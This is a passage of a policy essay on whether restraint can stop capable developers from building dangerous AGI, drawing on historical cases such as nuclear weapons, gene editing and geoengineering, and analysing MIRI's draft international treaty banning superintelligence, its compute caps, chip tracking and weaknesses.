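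Slowing down after taking the lead doesn't necessarily undo the acceleration either. Between mid-October and Amodei's announcement on 30 November, Google released four frontier models. A follower that sees the leader stop may also treat the pause as a chance to overtake. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* uses a model of a two-player race to argue that cutting off the follower's chip supply does not remove this temptation. In that model, the follower stops trying to overtake only when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it did before.

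## Past technologies that many could build: who held back and who did not

The leading AI companies have faced decisions about dangerous systems for only a few years, but governments and scientists have been deciding whether to build other dangerous technologies since at least the 1940s. Their choices can test the conditional step, which holds that if several actors can build a dangerous technology, at least one will. A case counts against the step only if several could have built the technology and none did. Most people who study these choices count the countries or laboratories that held back, but a technology that thirty states declined to build and one built still supports the step.

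### Nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks the world's arsenals. A tenth, South Africa, built six in the 1980s and later dismantled them. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries developed the capacity to build a bomb between 1939 and 2012, and that 10 of them built one. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32, treating a state as capable if it has ever had a working plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

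Other published counts run as high as 48, because researchers disagree about what a state needs. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, shows that some of these counts rest on weak measures. Stephen Meyer's count of 34 states in 1982 and Richard Stoll's of 48 in 1992 inferred expertise from signs such as whether a country made cars and had run a research reactor for three years. Stoll also assumed that any country could buy uranium. A later data set with similar measures rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one five years later. Sagan argues that the real limit is access to highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Chips may be the equivalent limit for AGI, in which case counting everyone who knows the methods would also greatly exaggerate the number of capable developers.

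On the narrower counts, about two-thirds of the states that could build a bomb never did. Some gave way to pressure. The United States forced South Korea to cancel a secret plutonium programme in 1976, as The Cipher Brief's *The Nuclear Arms Race Is Accelerating* recounts. Others, such as Japan and Germany, relied on American protection. Domestic politics also played a part. A nuclear energy programme gives a state much of the ability to build a bomb, but *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that states with such programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons, and argues that the programmes create political obstacles to doing so.

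States look more restrained if the count starts with those that explored nuclear weapons than if it starts with those that launched a programme. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, lists 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. (These may not be the same 31 countries as before, since a state can consider building a bomb without being able to, or be able to without considering it.) Of the countries that explored a programme, 32 per cent acquired weapons, compared with 59 per cent of those that launched one.

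The conditional step is that if several developers can build dangerous AGI, at least one will. The states that held back are not evidence against it, because others built the bomb. The United States did so in 1945, about as soon as it could, and the Soviet Union followed four years later. Suppose five AI developers decided independently, and each was as likely to hold back as the states in Fuhrmann and Tkach's count. The chance that at least one would build is 86 per cent. For an even chance that all five held back, each would need an 87 per cent chance of holding back, a much higher rate than states have managed with the bomb.

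Much of the restraint also depended on another country having nuclear weapons. A country under the American nuclear umbrella can do without its own bomb because the United States has one. Such protection is a good way to keep the number of nuclear states at nine or ten, but it could never have kept it at zero.

A single state building nuclear weapons was not enough to cause the harm people feared most, a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation. The United States destroyed two cities in 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Building a bomb and using it are separate decisions, and the threat of retaliation gives its owner a strong reason not to use it. The owner of a dangerous AGI might not get to make that second decision, because the system could cause harm before anyone chose to use it as a weapon.

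Even the existing restraint may not last. Martin, Tirone and Doyle, in *Trump's war with Iran may be ushering in a new nuclear age* (2026), report that more than 20 other states have the energy programmes, industry and engineers to start work on a bomb, and that governments now debate more openly whether to do so. Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026) cites a survey in which most South Koreans wanted nuclear weapons, amid worries about American protection. The Cipher Brief's article predicts that if Iran acquired a bomb, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Turkey would pursue one too. These states hold back for related reasons, so if one stops holding back, several others may do the same.

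### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), attributes it to moral horror, fear that such weapons would spread, and the United States' earlier decision to end its own offensive programme. Sharpe also points out that the choice was relatively easy, because nobody was making money from germ warfare and states had weapons that worked better.

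The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work went on at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. It employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. The programme continued until around the end of the Soviet Union, and the Russian government admitted to it in 1992. Iraq and South Africa ran smaller programmes in the 1980s. Dozens of other states with vaccine or drug industries could probably have developed biological weapons too, but most apparently did not.

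In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. The Soviet Union built a stockpile that could have caused a terrible epidemic, but never used it in a war, and no such epidemic followed. The programme is still a worse precedent than nuclear weapons for anyone who hopes that a promise will stop developers from building AGI. The Soviet Union had sponsored the treaty it broke and already had nuclear weapons to protect it. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union kept most of the programme hidden for nearly two decades.

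The leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a large scale and had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but they struggled to make effective weapons. In the early 1990s the cult tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, and failed. When members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in 1993, they used a strain that vets give to animals as a vaccine. In 1995 the cult released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands, even though the sarin was impure and the method of release was crude.

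So the Soviet Union was able to start a devastating epidemic but chose not to. Aum would gladly have started one if it had known how. The world has survived so far partly because the ability to cause such a disaster and the willingness to do it have rarely been found in the same group. As training gets cheaper, a group like Aum could become able to build AGI.

But this comparison makes AI look safer than it is. Killing millions with a weapon takes someone willing to kill, as Aum was, and such people are rare. A developer could cause a catastrophe with AGI while wanting only a useful product, a scientific triumph or a safer country, and willingness to build very capable AI systems is normal in the industry.

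### Editing and cloning people

In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that spliced DNA from one organism into another, because the experiments might create new diseases. Several laboratories could have carried on, but none is thought to have done so. The pause ended after about seven months, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, which still prohibited some experiments.

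A similar consensus on editing human embryos held for longer and then broke. Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on. From about 2013, the technique CRISPR made this possible for any good laboratory with experience of fertility treatment, and there were probably hundreds of these. At an international summit in 2015, the organising scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child followed. He Jiankui defended the work as helping families affected by HIV, so this may have been a case of the unilateralist's curse as well as of ambition.

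One defector, He Jiankui, broke the consensus against genetically engineering humans and exposed three children to unknown risks, but the practice didn't spread. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and in July 2025 an article in The Guardian still described him as the only scientist to have genetically engineered humans. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, finds it striking that countries have barely pursued human genetic engineering, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back.

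Human cloning is a better counterexample to the conditional step. Scottish scientists announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, and most people were revolted by the idea of cloning a person. Many countries banned it. According to the Guardian's article, human cloning has been technically possible for more than a decade, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has done it. A company linked to a religious sect said in 2002 that it had, but never produced evidence. There was no global treaty with inspectors, and at least a few people were openly willing to clone a person.

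A cloner would have had little to gain, though. The procedure would need many egg donors and surrogate mothers, most attempts would probably fail, and the result would be a baby much like those people can have more easily. Sharpe adds that experimenters would have to wait years to learn how a cloned child had turned out. Cloning shows that moral disgust and the threat of prison can be enough to hold people back when the temptation is weak. Some of the same forces held back gene editing, where the temptation was somewhat stronger, but only for five years.

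### Mirror life

The molecules of living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror organism would use the opposite set. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. They thought such bacteria were probably at least a decade away, and called on researchers not to make them and on funders not to pay for the work. Some of the scientists had themselves been working towards mirror cells.

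Mirror bacteria can't yet show whether someone will build a dangerous technology once several developers can, because nobody can make one. But they are the closest of these cases to dangerous AGI in one respect, which is that a single laboratory might be enough to cause a global disaster, whatever it intended, because the bacteria could copy themselves.

Mirror life is easier to hold back because nobody has built it yet. Jeffrey Heninger, in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, argues that it is much easier to stop a technology from being developed than to stop it from spreading. Developing one takes capital, educated people and a stable legal system, and countries that flout international norms seldom have all three. Once a technology exists, others can copy the design and can see that it is worth having. Restraint is also easier because chemists can keep making individual mirror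 molecules, which may be useful as drugs, without building a whole organism. AI developers have no such clear place to stop, since the dangerous model may be just the next and most profitable version of the one before.

### What studies of restraint have found

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected a much wider range of cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). In some, people only delayed a technology. Inventors in England avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. In others, governments gave up promising weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radioactive weapon meant to contaminate large areas, although an attempt to ban it by treaty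 had failed.

Maas finds that states held back for various reasons. Some governments thought the technology would not work or would cost too much, and others dropped it because of infighting, instability or diplomatic bargaining. In a few cases, they seem to have held back because of the risks, their treaty commitments or public pressure. Maas concludes that states have shown more restraint than one would predict from their self-interest, and often more than people at the time expected. Another version of the essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint, and lessons for AI*, gives this as a reason to be "slightly more optimistic" about restraint in future.

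Grace also argues that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than many assume. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed half a million people a year worldwide. Minor obstacles can also delay a valuable technology when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans every year.

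AI Impacts has studied three cases more closely, and its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes what they have in common. Many countries have restricted nuclear power, at a cost of up to tens of billions of dollars a year. Drug companies did not test covid vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers until regulators had approved several vaccines, although doing so sooner might have saved many thousands of lives. No country has tried to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere.

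Strong social norms held people back in nuclear power, medicine and efforts to cool the planet. In nuclear power and medicine, the norms worked by making companies and researchers follow regulations. Regulators tend to refuse approval because they get the blame if something they approve goes wrong and little credit if it goes well. The norm against cooling the planet worked by making the subject taboo among climate scientists. Limits on use also slowed development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce the number of new plants and companies had fewer chances to learn from building them.

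Of the three, only cooling the planet is something nobody has gone ahead with. Italy's ban on nuclear power did not stop France from using it, and researchers eventually ran a covid trial of this kind. Cooling the planet deserves more attention in this debate because it is almost exactly the example that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg used for the unilateralist's curse. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year. By the middle of the century, a large country could gain at least tens of billions a year. Many countries could afford it and could start alone, but none has done so.

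The main reason seems to be that little research has been done into the risks, because most climate scientists and some environmental groups have opposed it. That restraint weakened after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject in 2006, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. In 2022 an American start-up released a couple of balloons over Mexico carrying far too little sulphur dioxide to affect the climate, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. Any serious attempt would take years of visible flights, which would give other countries time to object. The temptation is likely to grow, because warming may do much more damage by mid-century than it does now.

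### Why the cases give no base rate

These studies can't show how often people hold back from a dangerous technology that several of them could build, because of how they chose their cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for technologies that people had resisted, by brainstorming, asking around and searching existing writing. Maas had gathered about 160 candidates for the longer list, many of which still needed checking. Nobody has counted the technologies that people went ahead and built. Even if all 160 candidates were cases of restraint, the rate would be 50 per cent if there have been 320 dangerous and tempting technologies in total, and 1 per cent if there have been 16,000.

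The cases also vary in strength. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a feeling that petrol engines were more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists airships, land mines and dietary rules among the plausible cases that AI Impacts has yet to investigate. Many of the examples involve delay, or restraint in one country only, and no number of such examples would refute the claim that if several developers can build dangerous AGI, some inevitably will.

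People can also make the opposite error. They remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed better than the proposals that went nowhere. Maas suspects that they therefore underestimate restraint, and that when they do come across an example, they assume the technology would never have worked anyway. That assumption is sometimes wrong, but it is hard to correct because it is difficult to prove that something nobody built would have worked.

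A more useful measure for the conditional step is how long everyone who was able to go ahead held back:

| Technology | Who could | Who did | How long all of them held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | About 31 states | 10 states | Hardly at all |
| Biological weapons after the 1972 treaty | Probably dozens of states | At least 3 states | Not at all |
| Suspended gene-splicing experiments | Several laboratories | Nobody | About 7 months, until new rules |
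| Heritable gene editing | Probably hundreds of laboratories | 1 team | About 5 years |
| Human cloning | Unknown, probably many laboratories | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | More than 10 years so far |
| Cooling the planet | Many states | Nobody on a serious scale | Decades so far |

We can't estimate a probability from six hand-picked cases either, but their order is suggestive. States failed to hold back from the two technologies that promised an advantage over an enemy. The longest periods of restraint involve a technology with hardly any buyers and one that mostly benefits other people.

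### How far AI resembles these cases

Developers have strong commercial incentives to build AI at every stage, including before it becomes dangerous. Maas lists features that seem to have helped restraint in the past, including a long, uncertain path to the finished technology with no profit along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike. AI has these weakly or not at all. A model partway to AGI can earn billions that fund the next one, while a partly built nuclear bomb earns nothing. Civil nuclear power does pay for itself while giving a state some of what it needs for a bomb, yet it has not led to many more bombs. This is somewhat reassuring, but improving a power station doesn't turn it into a weapon, whereas improving an AI model could make it dangerous.

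AI companies and their investors also expect to capture a large share of the value they create. Developers of the past technologies that AI Impacts studied might not have been able to, which it regards as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Most of the gains from nuclear power would have been better public health, and a drug company could not have charged for all the lives that an earlier vaccine would have saved. It is therefore unclear whether anyone turned down $10 billion or $1 trillion.

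It is less clear whether AGI would be as hard to hide as nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme needs special materials and plants that are hard to disguise, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. But AGI may need so many chips that only a few sites in the world could train it, which would make it more like nuclear weapons than biological ones. Secrecy allowed the Soviet Union to cheat on the biological weapons treaty for years while most of the world believed the treaty was working.

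The most important difference between these technologies and AGI is how much failure the world can tolerate. AI Impacts notes that most past technologies did harm in proportion to how much of them people built, so two nuclear power stations were about twice as worrying as one. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, regulating AI as successfully as nuclear power would not be enough. He Jiankui's experiment was a failure of restraint, but the world could absorb it, punish him and learn from it. Nine states having nuclear weapons is worrying, but people have lived with it. With AGI, restraint by all but one of the capable developers would still be a failure if the remaining one built a system that killed everyone.

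Grace compares an AGI that would probably destroy its makers to a machine that only harms its owner, which nobody has a strong economic incentive to build. AI Impacts looked for cases in which the harm would fall on others, and even then people sometimes held back. A developer who expects to die in the catastrophe has a stronger reason to stop than geneticists had. Teller's giant bomb may be the closest precedent, because its owner would have almost no use for a weapon that large.

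Developers disagree about what AGI will do, whereas nobody disputed what Teller's bomb would do. Self-preservation becomes a strong reason for restraint only once nearly all capable developers agree about the danger. Even then, a developer may go ahead if it expects a rival to, as in the race models.

Restraint over AGI might also have to last much longer than it did in most of these precedents. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith supports efforts to slow AI but doubts that the world could sustain them for several decades. Many actors could develop AI unsafely, governments might withdraw from an agreement when their leaders changed, and research on algorithms is hard to police. Sharpe points out that the most encouraging agreements, on nuclear tests, weapons in space and germ warfare, date from roughly 1963 to 1975, when the superpowers may have been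 unusually ready to cooperate.

### Which version of the step survives

The record refutes the conditional step if it means that whenever several people can build a dangerous technology, one of them soon will. Biologists paused their experiments, no one appears to have cloned a person, and no country has tried to cool the planet. In each case, someone could have said that it would take only one person or country to go ahead, with about as much confidence as people now say this about AGI.

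Past restraint doesn't refute the weaker claim that somebody will probably build a dangerous technology when it promises a large advantage over rivals, several of them can build it, and they disagree about the danger or can hide their work. The atomic bomb and the Soviet biological weapons programme both fit that claim. AGI meets most of the same conditions and also promises large profits. A few decades of restraint also can't refute the claim that somebody will eventually use a dangerous technology, since a country could still start spraying particles into the stratosphere next year to cool the planet.

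The five years between the arrival of CRISPR and the first gene-edited babies may be the most instructive figure, because AGI developers only need to hold back until AGI can be made safe. During those years, little more than a shared opinion among scientists and some national rules kept hundreds of laboratories from making edited babies. Similar restraint would be enough for AGI if making it safe takes three years from the time several developers can build it. If it takes twenty, AGI would need something closer to the taboo on human cloning, even though far more people want AGI than want cloning.

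## A globally enforced ban

If a taboo can't hold developers back for as long as it takes to make AGI safe, a globally enforced ban might. Such a ban would prohibit every capable developer from building dangerous AGI, backed by verification and penalties.

A ban must meet three requirements to defeat the conditional step. It must cover every developer that can build dangerous AGI now or becomes able to later. Somebody must be able to detect violations early enough to act on them. And developers must expect other states to stop anyone who breaks the ban, because otherwise they could break it openly.

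### Why it has to cover everyone

A ban that left out a single capable developer could still fail, because the chance that someone builds dangerous AGI is at least as high as the chance that this developer does. The developers most determined to build it are also the most likely to stay outside a treaty.

A developer outside the ban also weakens members' incentive to stay in it. In the earlier example, a developer that could stop its rival by finishing first did better to build if it thought the rival had more than a 1/6 chance of building. An outsider with a 50% chance of building would therefore give some members a reason to leave.

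Verification has the opposite effect. Suppose a member thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival will try to cheat. With the same payoffs, waiting is worth 0.72 and building is worth 0.8, so it builds. If inspectors would catch and stop four out of five attempts, the chance that the rival succeeds falls to 6 per cent. Waiting is then worth 0.864, so the member waits, even though it trusts its rival no more than before.

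A partial ban could still buy time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce a ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. But they think making AI safe could take decades.

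### The agreement MIRI drafted

The most detailed proposal for a ban is a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. It prohibits superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An AGI that automated AI research could quickly lead to superintelligence, so they set the limits low enough to stop progress before anyone builds such an AGI. The ban would therefore cover dangerous AGI too.

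The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. These two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would make decisions unanimously and oversee a technical body that does the daily work. The team expects nearly all other states to join, partly because of the two countries' influence and partly because only members could keep buying AI chips.

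The simplest way to cheat would be to train a large model in an ordinary data centre. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is strict enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, exceeded it, and 50 to 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

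A developer could also start from one of today's powerful models, many of which anyone can download. The draft caps further training of older models at 10^23 operations. It doesn't ban their use, since trying to stop that would be hopeless once copies are everywhere.

To stop members from hiding chips, the draft requires them to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) into declared sites within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. Governments would look for undeclared clusters using sales records, electricity consumption, satellite images and informants. Members would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum.

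New chips should be easier to track than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a type of machine needed to produce them. Inspectors at a few factories could track most new chips to declared sites, although China is developing its own supply chain. Taiwan's disputed status complicates inspections there, but it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

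An operator might claim that its declared chips were running a chatbot when they were training a new model. To check the operator's account, inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, install cameras, and repeat some of the work. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could make a site useless for training. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

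States that didn't join would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, members could also launch narrow cyber or military attacks on the project's facilities, but only in an emergency or after trying everything else. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit other harm and end the attacks once the project stopped.

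Members would keep their chips and know-how, so they could still build dangerous AGI. Their restraint would refute the claim that if several developers can build it, some inevitably will. The export controls target the first premise, that several developers can build it, by keeping outsiders from gaining the ability.

### How a fixed cap weakens

A cap on training compute limits how many operations a developer uses, but better methods let it achieve more with each one. If efficiency grows by a factor of g every year, a run of C operations is worth

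C × g^t

after t years, measured by how many operations the original methods would have needed for the same result. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, a run at the cap is worth 36 times as much after two years. To keep the strongest permitted model at the same level, governments would have to lower the cap from 10^24 operations to about 3 × 10^22. They would also have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to less than half of one. By MIRI's comparison of an H100 with consumer hardware, that is roughly the power of one to four home computers.

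Scher and colleagues assumed a threefold yearly gain, based on an older estimate. They write that even at that rate, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if governments could do it. Progress can also come in jumps, and a government might get little warning of the next one. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

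The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training across scattered sites, or produce better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. Each member would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers and penalised violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects.

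How long the cap remained useful would depend mostly on how well these limits worked. The last column shows when a run of 10^24 operations would match a run of 10^26 with the methods available at the start:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Worth of a capped run after two years | Time until it matches a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 1.4 times as much | 25 years |
| 1.5-fold | 2.3 times as much | 11 years |
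| Threefold | 9 times as much | 4 years |
| Sixfold | 36 times as much | 2.6 years |

Research limits that slowed progress without stopping it could thus keep the cap effective for a few decades instead of under three years. The true starting rate is very uncertain, and small runs may benefit less from progress than large ones, so the cap could last longer than the bottom rows suggest. But delaying the treaty would also weaken the cap. At the sixfold rate, a run of 10^24 operations in late 2026 would achieve as much as a run of about 6 × 10^24 in late 2025. That is more than the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, a model the draft's cap would have prohibited.

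It would be hard to define which research to restrict. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible. Westover and Sheffield (2026) favor a broad definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which addresses the similar problem of limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, because companies will relabel their activities to avoid the limit. A broad definition would be harder to evade but would stop more useful research, including some safety research.

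Scher and colleagues think governments could keep track of the people most important to AI development. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only a few hundred are critical. But millions of people know the basics of AI, and Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of them could work unnoticed on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers. If that work succeeded, tracking AI chips might no longer help enforce a ban.

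### What Anthropic's training figures mean for the limits

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic revealed how little compute some leading models need. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less.

backslashN (2026) concluded in *backslashN's Shortform* that this was very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Another reader replied that the statement covered only most of the year's models, so the most powerful ones might have used more.

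The draft's cap is 10^24 FLOPs, a hundredth of 10^26, so it would still have prohibited any of these models that used more than that. A law that applied only above 10^26 would not have covered most of them, a point that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made in remarks reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported a Californian AI law, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers.

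The figures have worse implications for hidden chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Larger clusters would be proportionally faster if they ran as efficiently:

| H100s in a hidden cluster | How hard it would be to find | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^25 | Time for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
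| 100 | Perhaps very hard | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 1 day | 12 days |

If training a leading model takes 10^26 operations, a secret project would have to hide something like 10,000 chips for four months. If 10^25 is enough, the project could finish as quickly with 1,000 chips, which intelligence agencies might not find. The project would also need computing power for experiments, and it would need methods that the leading companies keep secret, so a ban would have to prevent the theft of those methods as well as the movement of chips.

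A cheat could also spread its chips over many sites. To perform 10^26 operations in a year, it would need about 3,200 H100s, or 200 clusters of 16, which would have cost around $100 million at 2025 prices. The draft treats small clusters as a single large cluster if they work together over a network, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection. Slow links between sites make this kind of training difficult, and the draft also restricts research into better methods to keep it that way.

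The draft's other technical assumption may already be out of date. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing AI systems couldn't do much to advance AI research by themselves. They warned that if developers built systems that could, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, and that this would require more invasive measures.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that this point may have arrived. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI systems doing research probably accounted for most of the increase.

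The draft treaty would let existing systems keep running in declared data centres. Inspectors would then have to distinguish forbidden AI research from ordinary programming, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than noticing that someone is training a new model.

METR's investigation also illustrates the risk that inspections will leak information useful to other developers. To avoid this, Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would examine training code from each other's countries. They would be supervised and couldn't take any data away, but they would remember what they had read. Scher and colleagues list leaks of this kind among the risks of their proposal.

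### If the United States or China cheats

The draft treaty is weakest against violations by either of its two founding members. A member that suspects a secret project can request a challenge inspection, and the host country has to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's order. Each country can receive up to 20 such inspections a year. But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and both founders sit on it, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a ruling that it had broken the treaty.

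Enforcement between the two would therefore depend on their own intelligence agencies, which they are expected to use under the draft, and on what each might do if it caught the other violating the treaty. If one refused an inspection, the other would at least be warned. Neither country is likely to accept a treaty that the other could enforce against it at will, so this weakness may be necessary to get both to join.

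The founders would find it much easier to restrain everyone else. Even so, detection would have to be very reliable. If governments have a 90 per cent chance of catching each secret project in time, and five independent projects try, there is a 41 per cent chance that governments fail to catch at least one in time. The ban works much better if the threat of discovery and punishment keeps most projects from starting.

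Scher and colleagues considered having members destroy their chips and dismantle the factories that make them. A state that wanted to break the ban might then need a decade or more to build the necessary equipment, giving others far longer to intervene. They chose monitoring instead because it would let people keep using existing AI, but monitoring leaves much less time to stop a violator. The same problem arises when a state withdraws, which requires a year's notice. If it still had 100,000 H100s at the end of that year, it could perform 10^26 operations in 12 days, so the coalition would have to remove or disable its chips before the year ended.

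### What a ban would cost and how it could end

People could keep using existing models under the draft, and the technical body could approve larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. But they would forgo any benefits of more capable general-purpose models, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues accept this because they regard even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as intolerable. Their case is weaker for someone who thinks the risk is a small fraction of that, or that five more years of safety research would be enough.

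Some people expect AI systems to do most of that safety research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGIs could solve the problem quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance but would also be more dangerous to build.

Critics could also object that a ban would concentrate power. Governments would monitor data centres and track researchers, and two of them would hold a veto over AI development everywhere. Scher and colleagues reply that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with very little public oversight. This assumes that those people could control it, which the team thinks unlikely, so the reply is mainly meant for people who are more optimistic about safety. Anyone who shares the team's pessimism has to choose between more government surveillance and a probable catastrophe.

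The draft doesn't specify exactly when the ban should end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions, including a field of safety research with a years-long record of solving problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence cautiously. Any fundamental change to the treaty would need the consent of every Executive Council member, so the United States or China could keep the ban in force indefinitely. Either could also withdraw with a year's notice.

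Evidence that the conditions had been met would be hard to get during a ban. Amodei's argument that researchers learn little about dangerous models by studying weak ones also applies. Researchers could still study the strongest models built before the ban, but a method that worked on those might fail on the first more powerful system trained afterwards.

### Where the politics stands

MIRI's team acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for its treaty, but says this is true of many policies until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them possible. It suggests reaching the treaty in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking their own chips. Later, they would warn each other of major training runs and test verification methods together, before agreeing to binding limits. Gradual steps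 are more realistic than a sudden treaty, but the eventual cap becomes harder to enforce with every year they take.

Some prominent scientists already support a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it. The statement leaves the details of enforcement to governments.

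The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a much more modest set of voluntary commitments. Altman described it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safety, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

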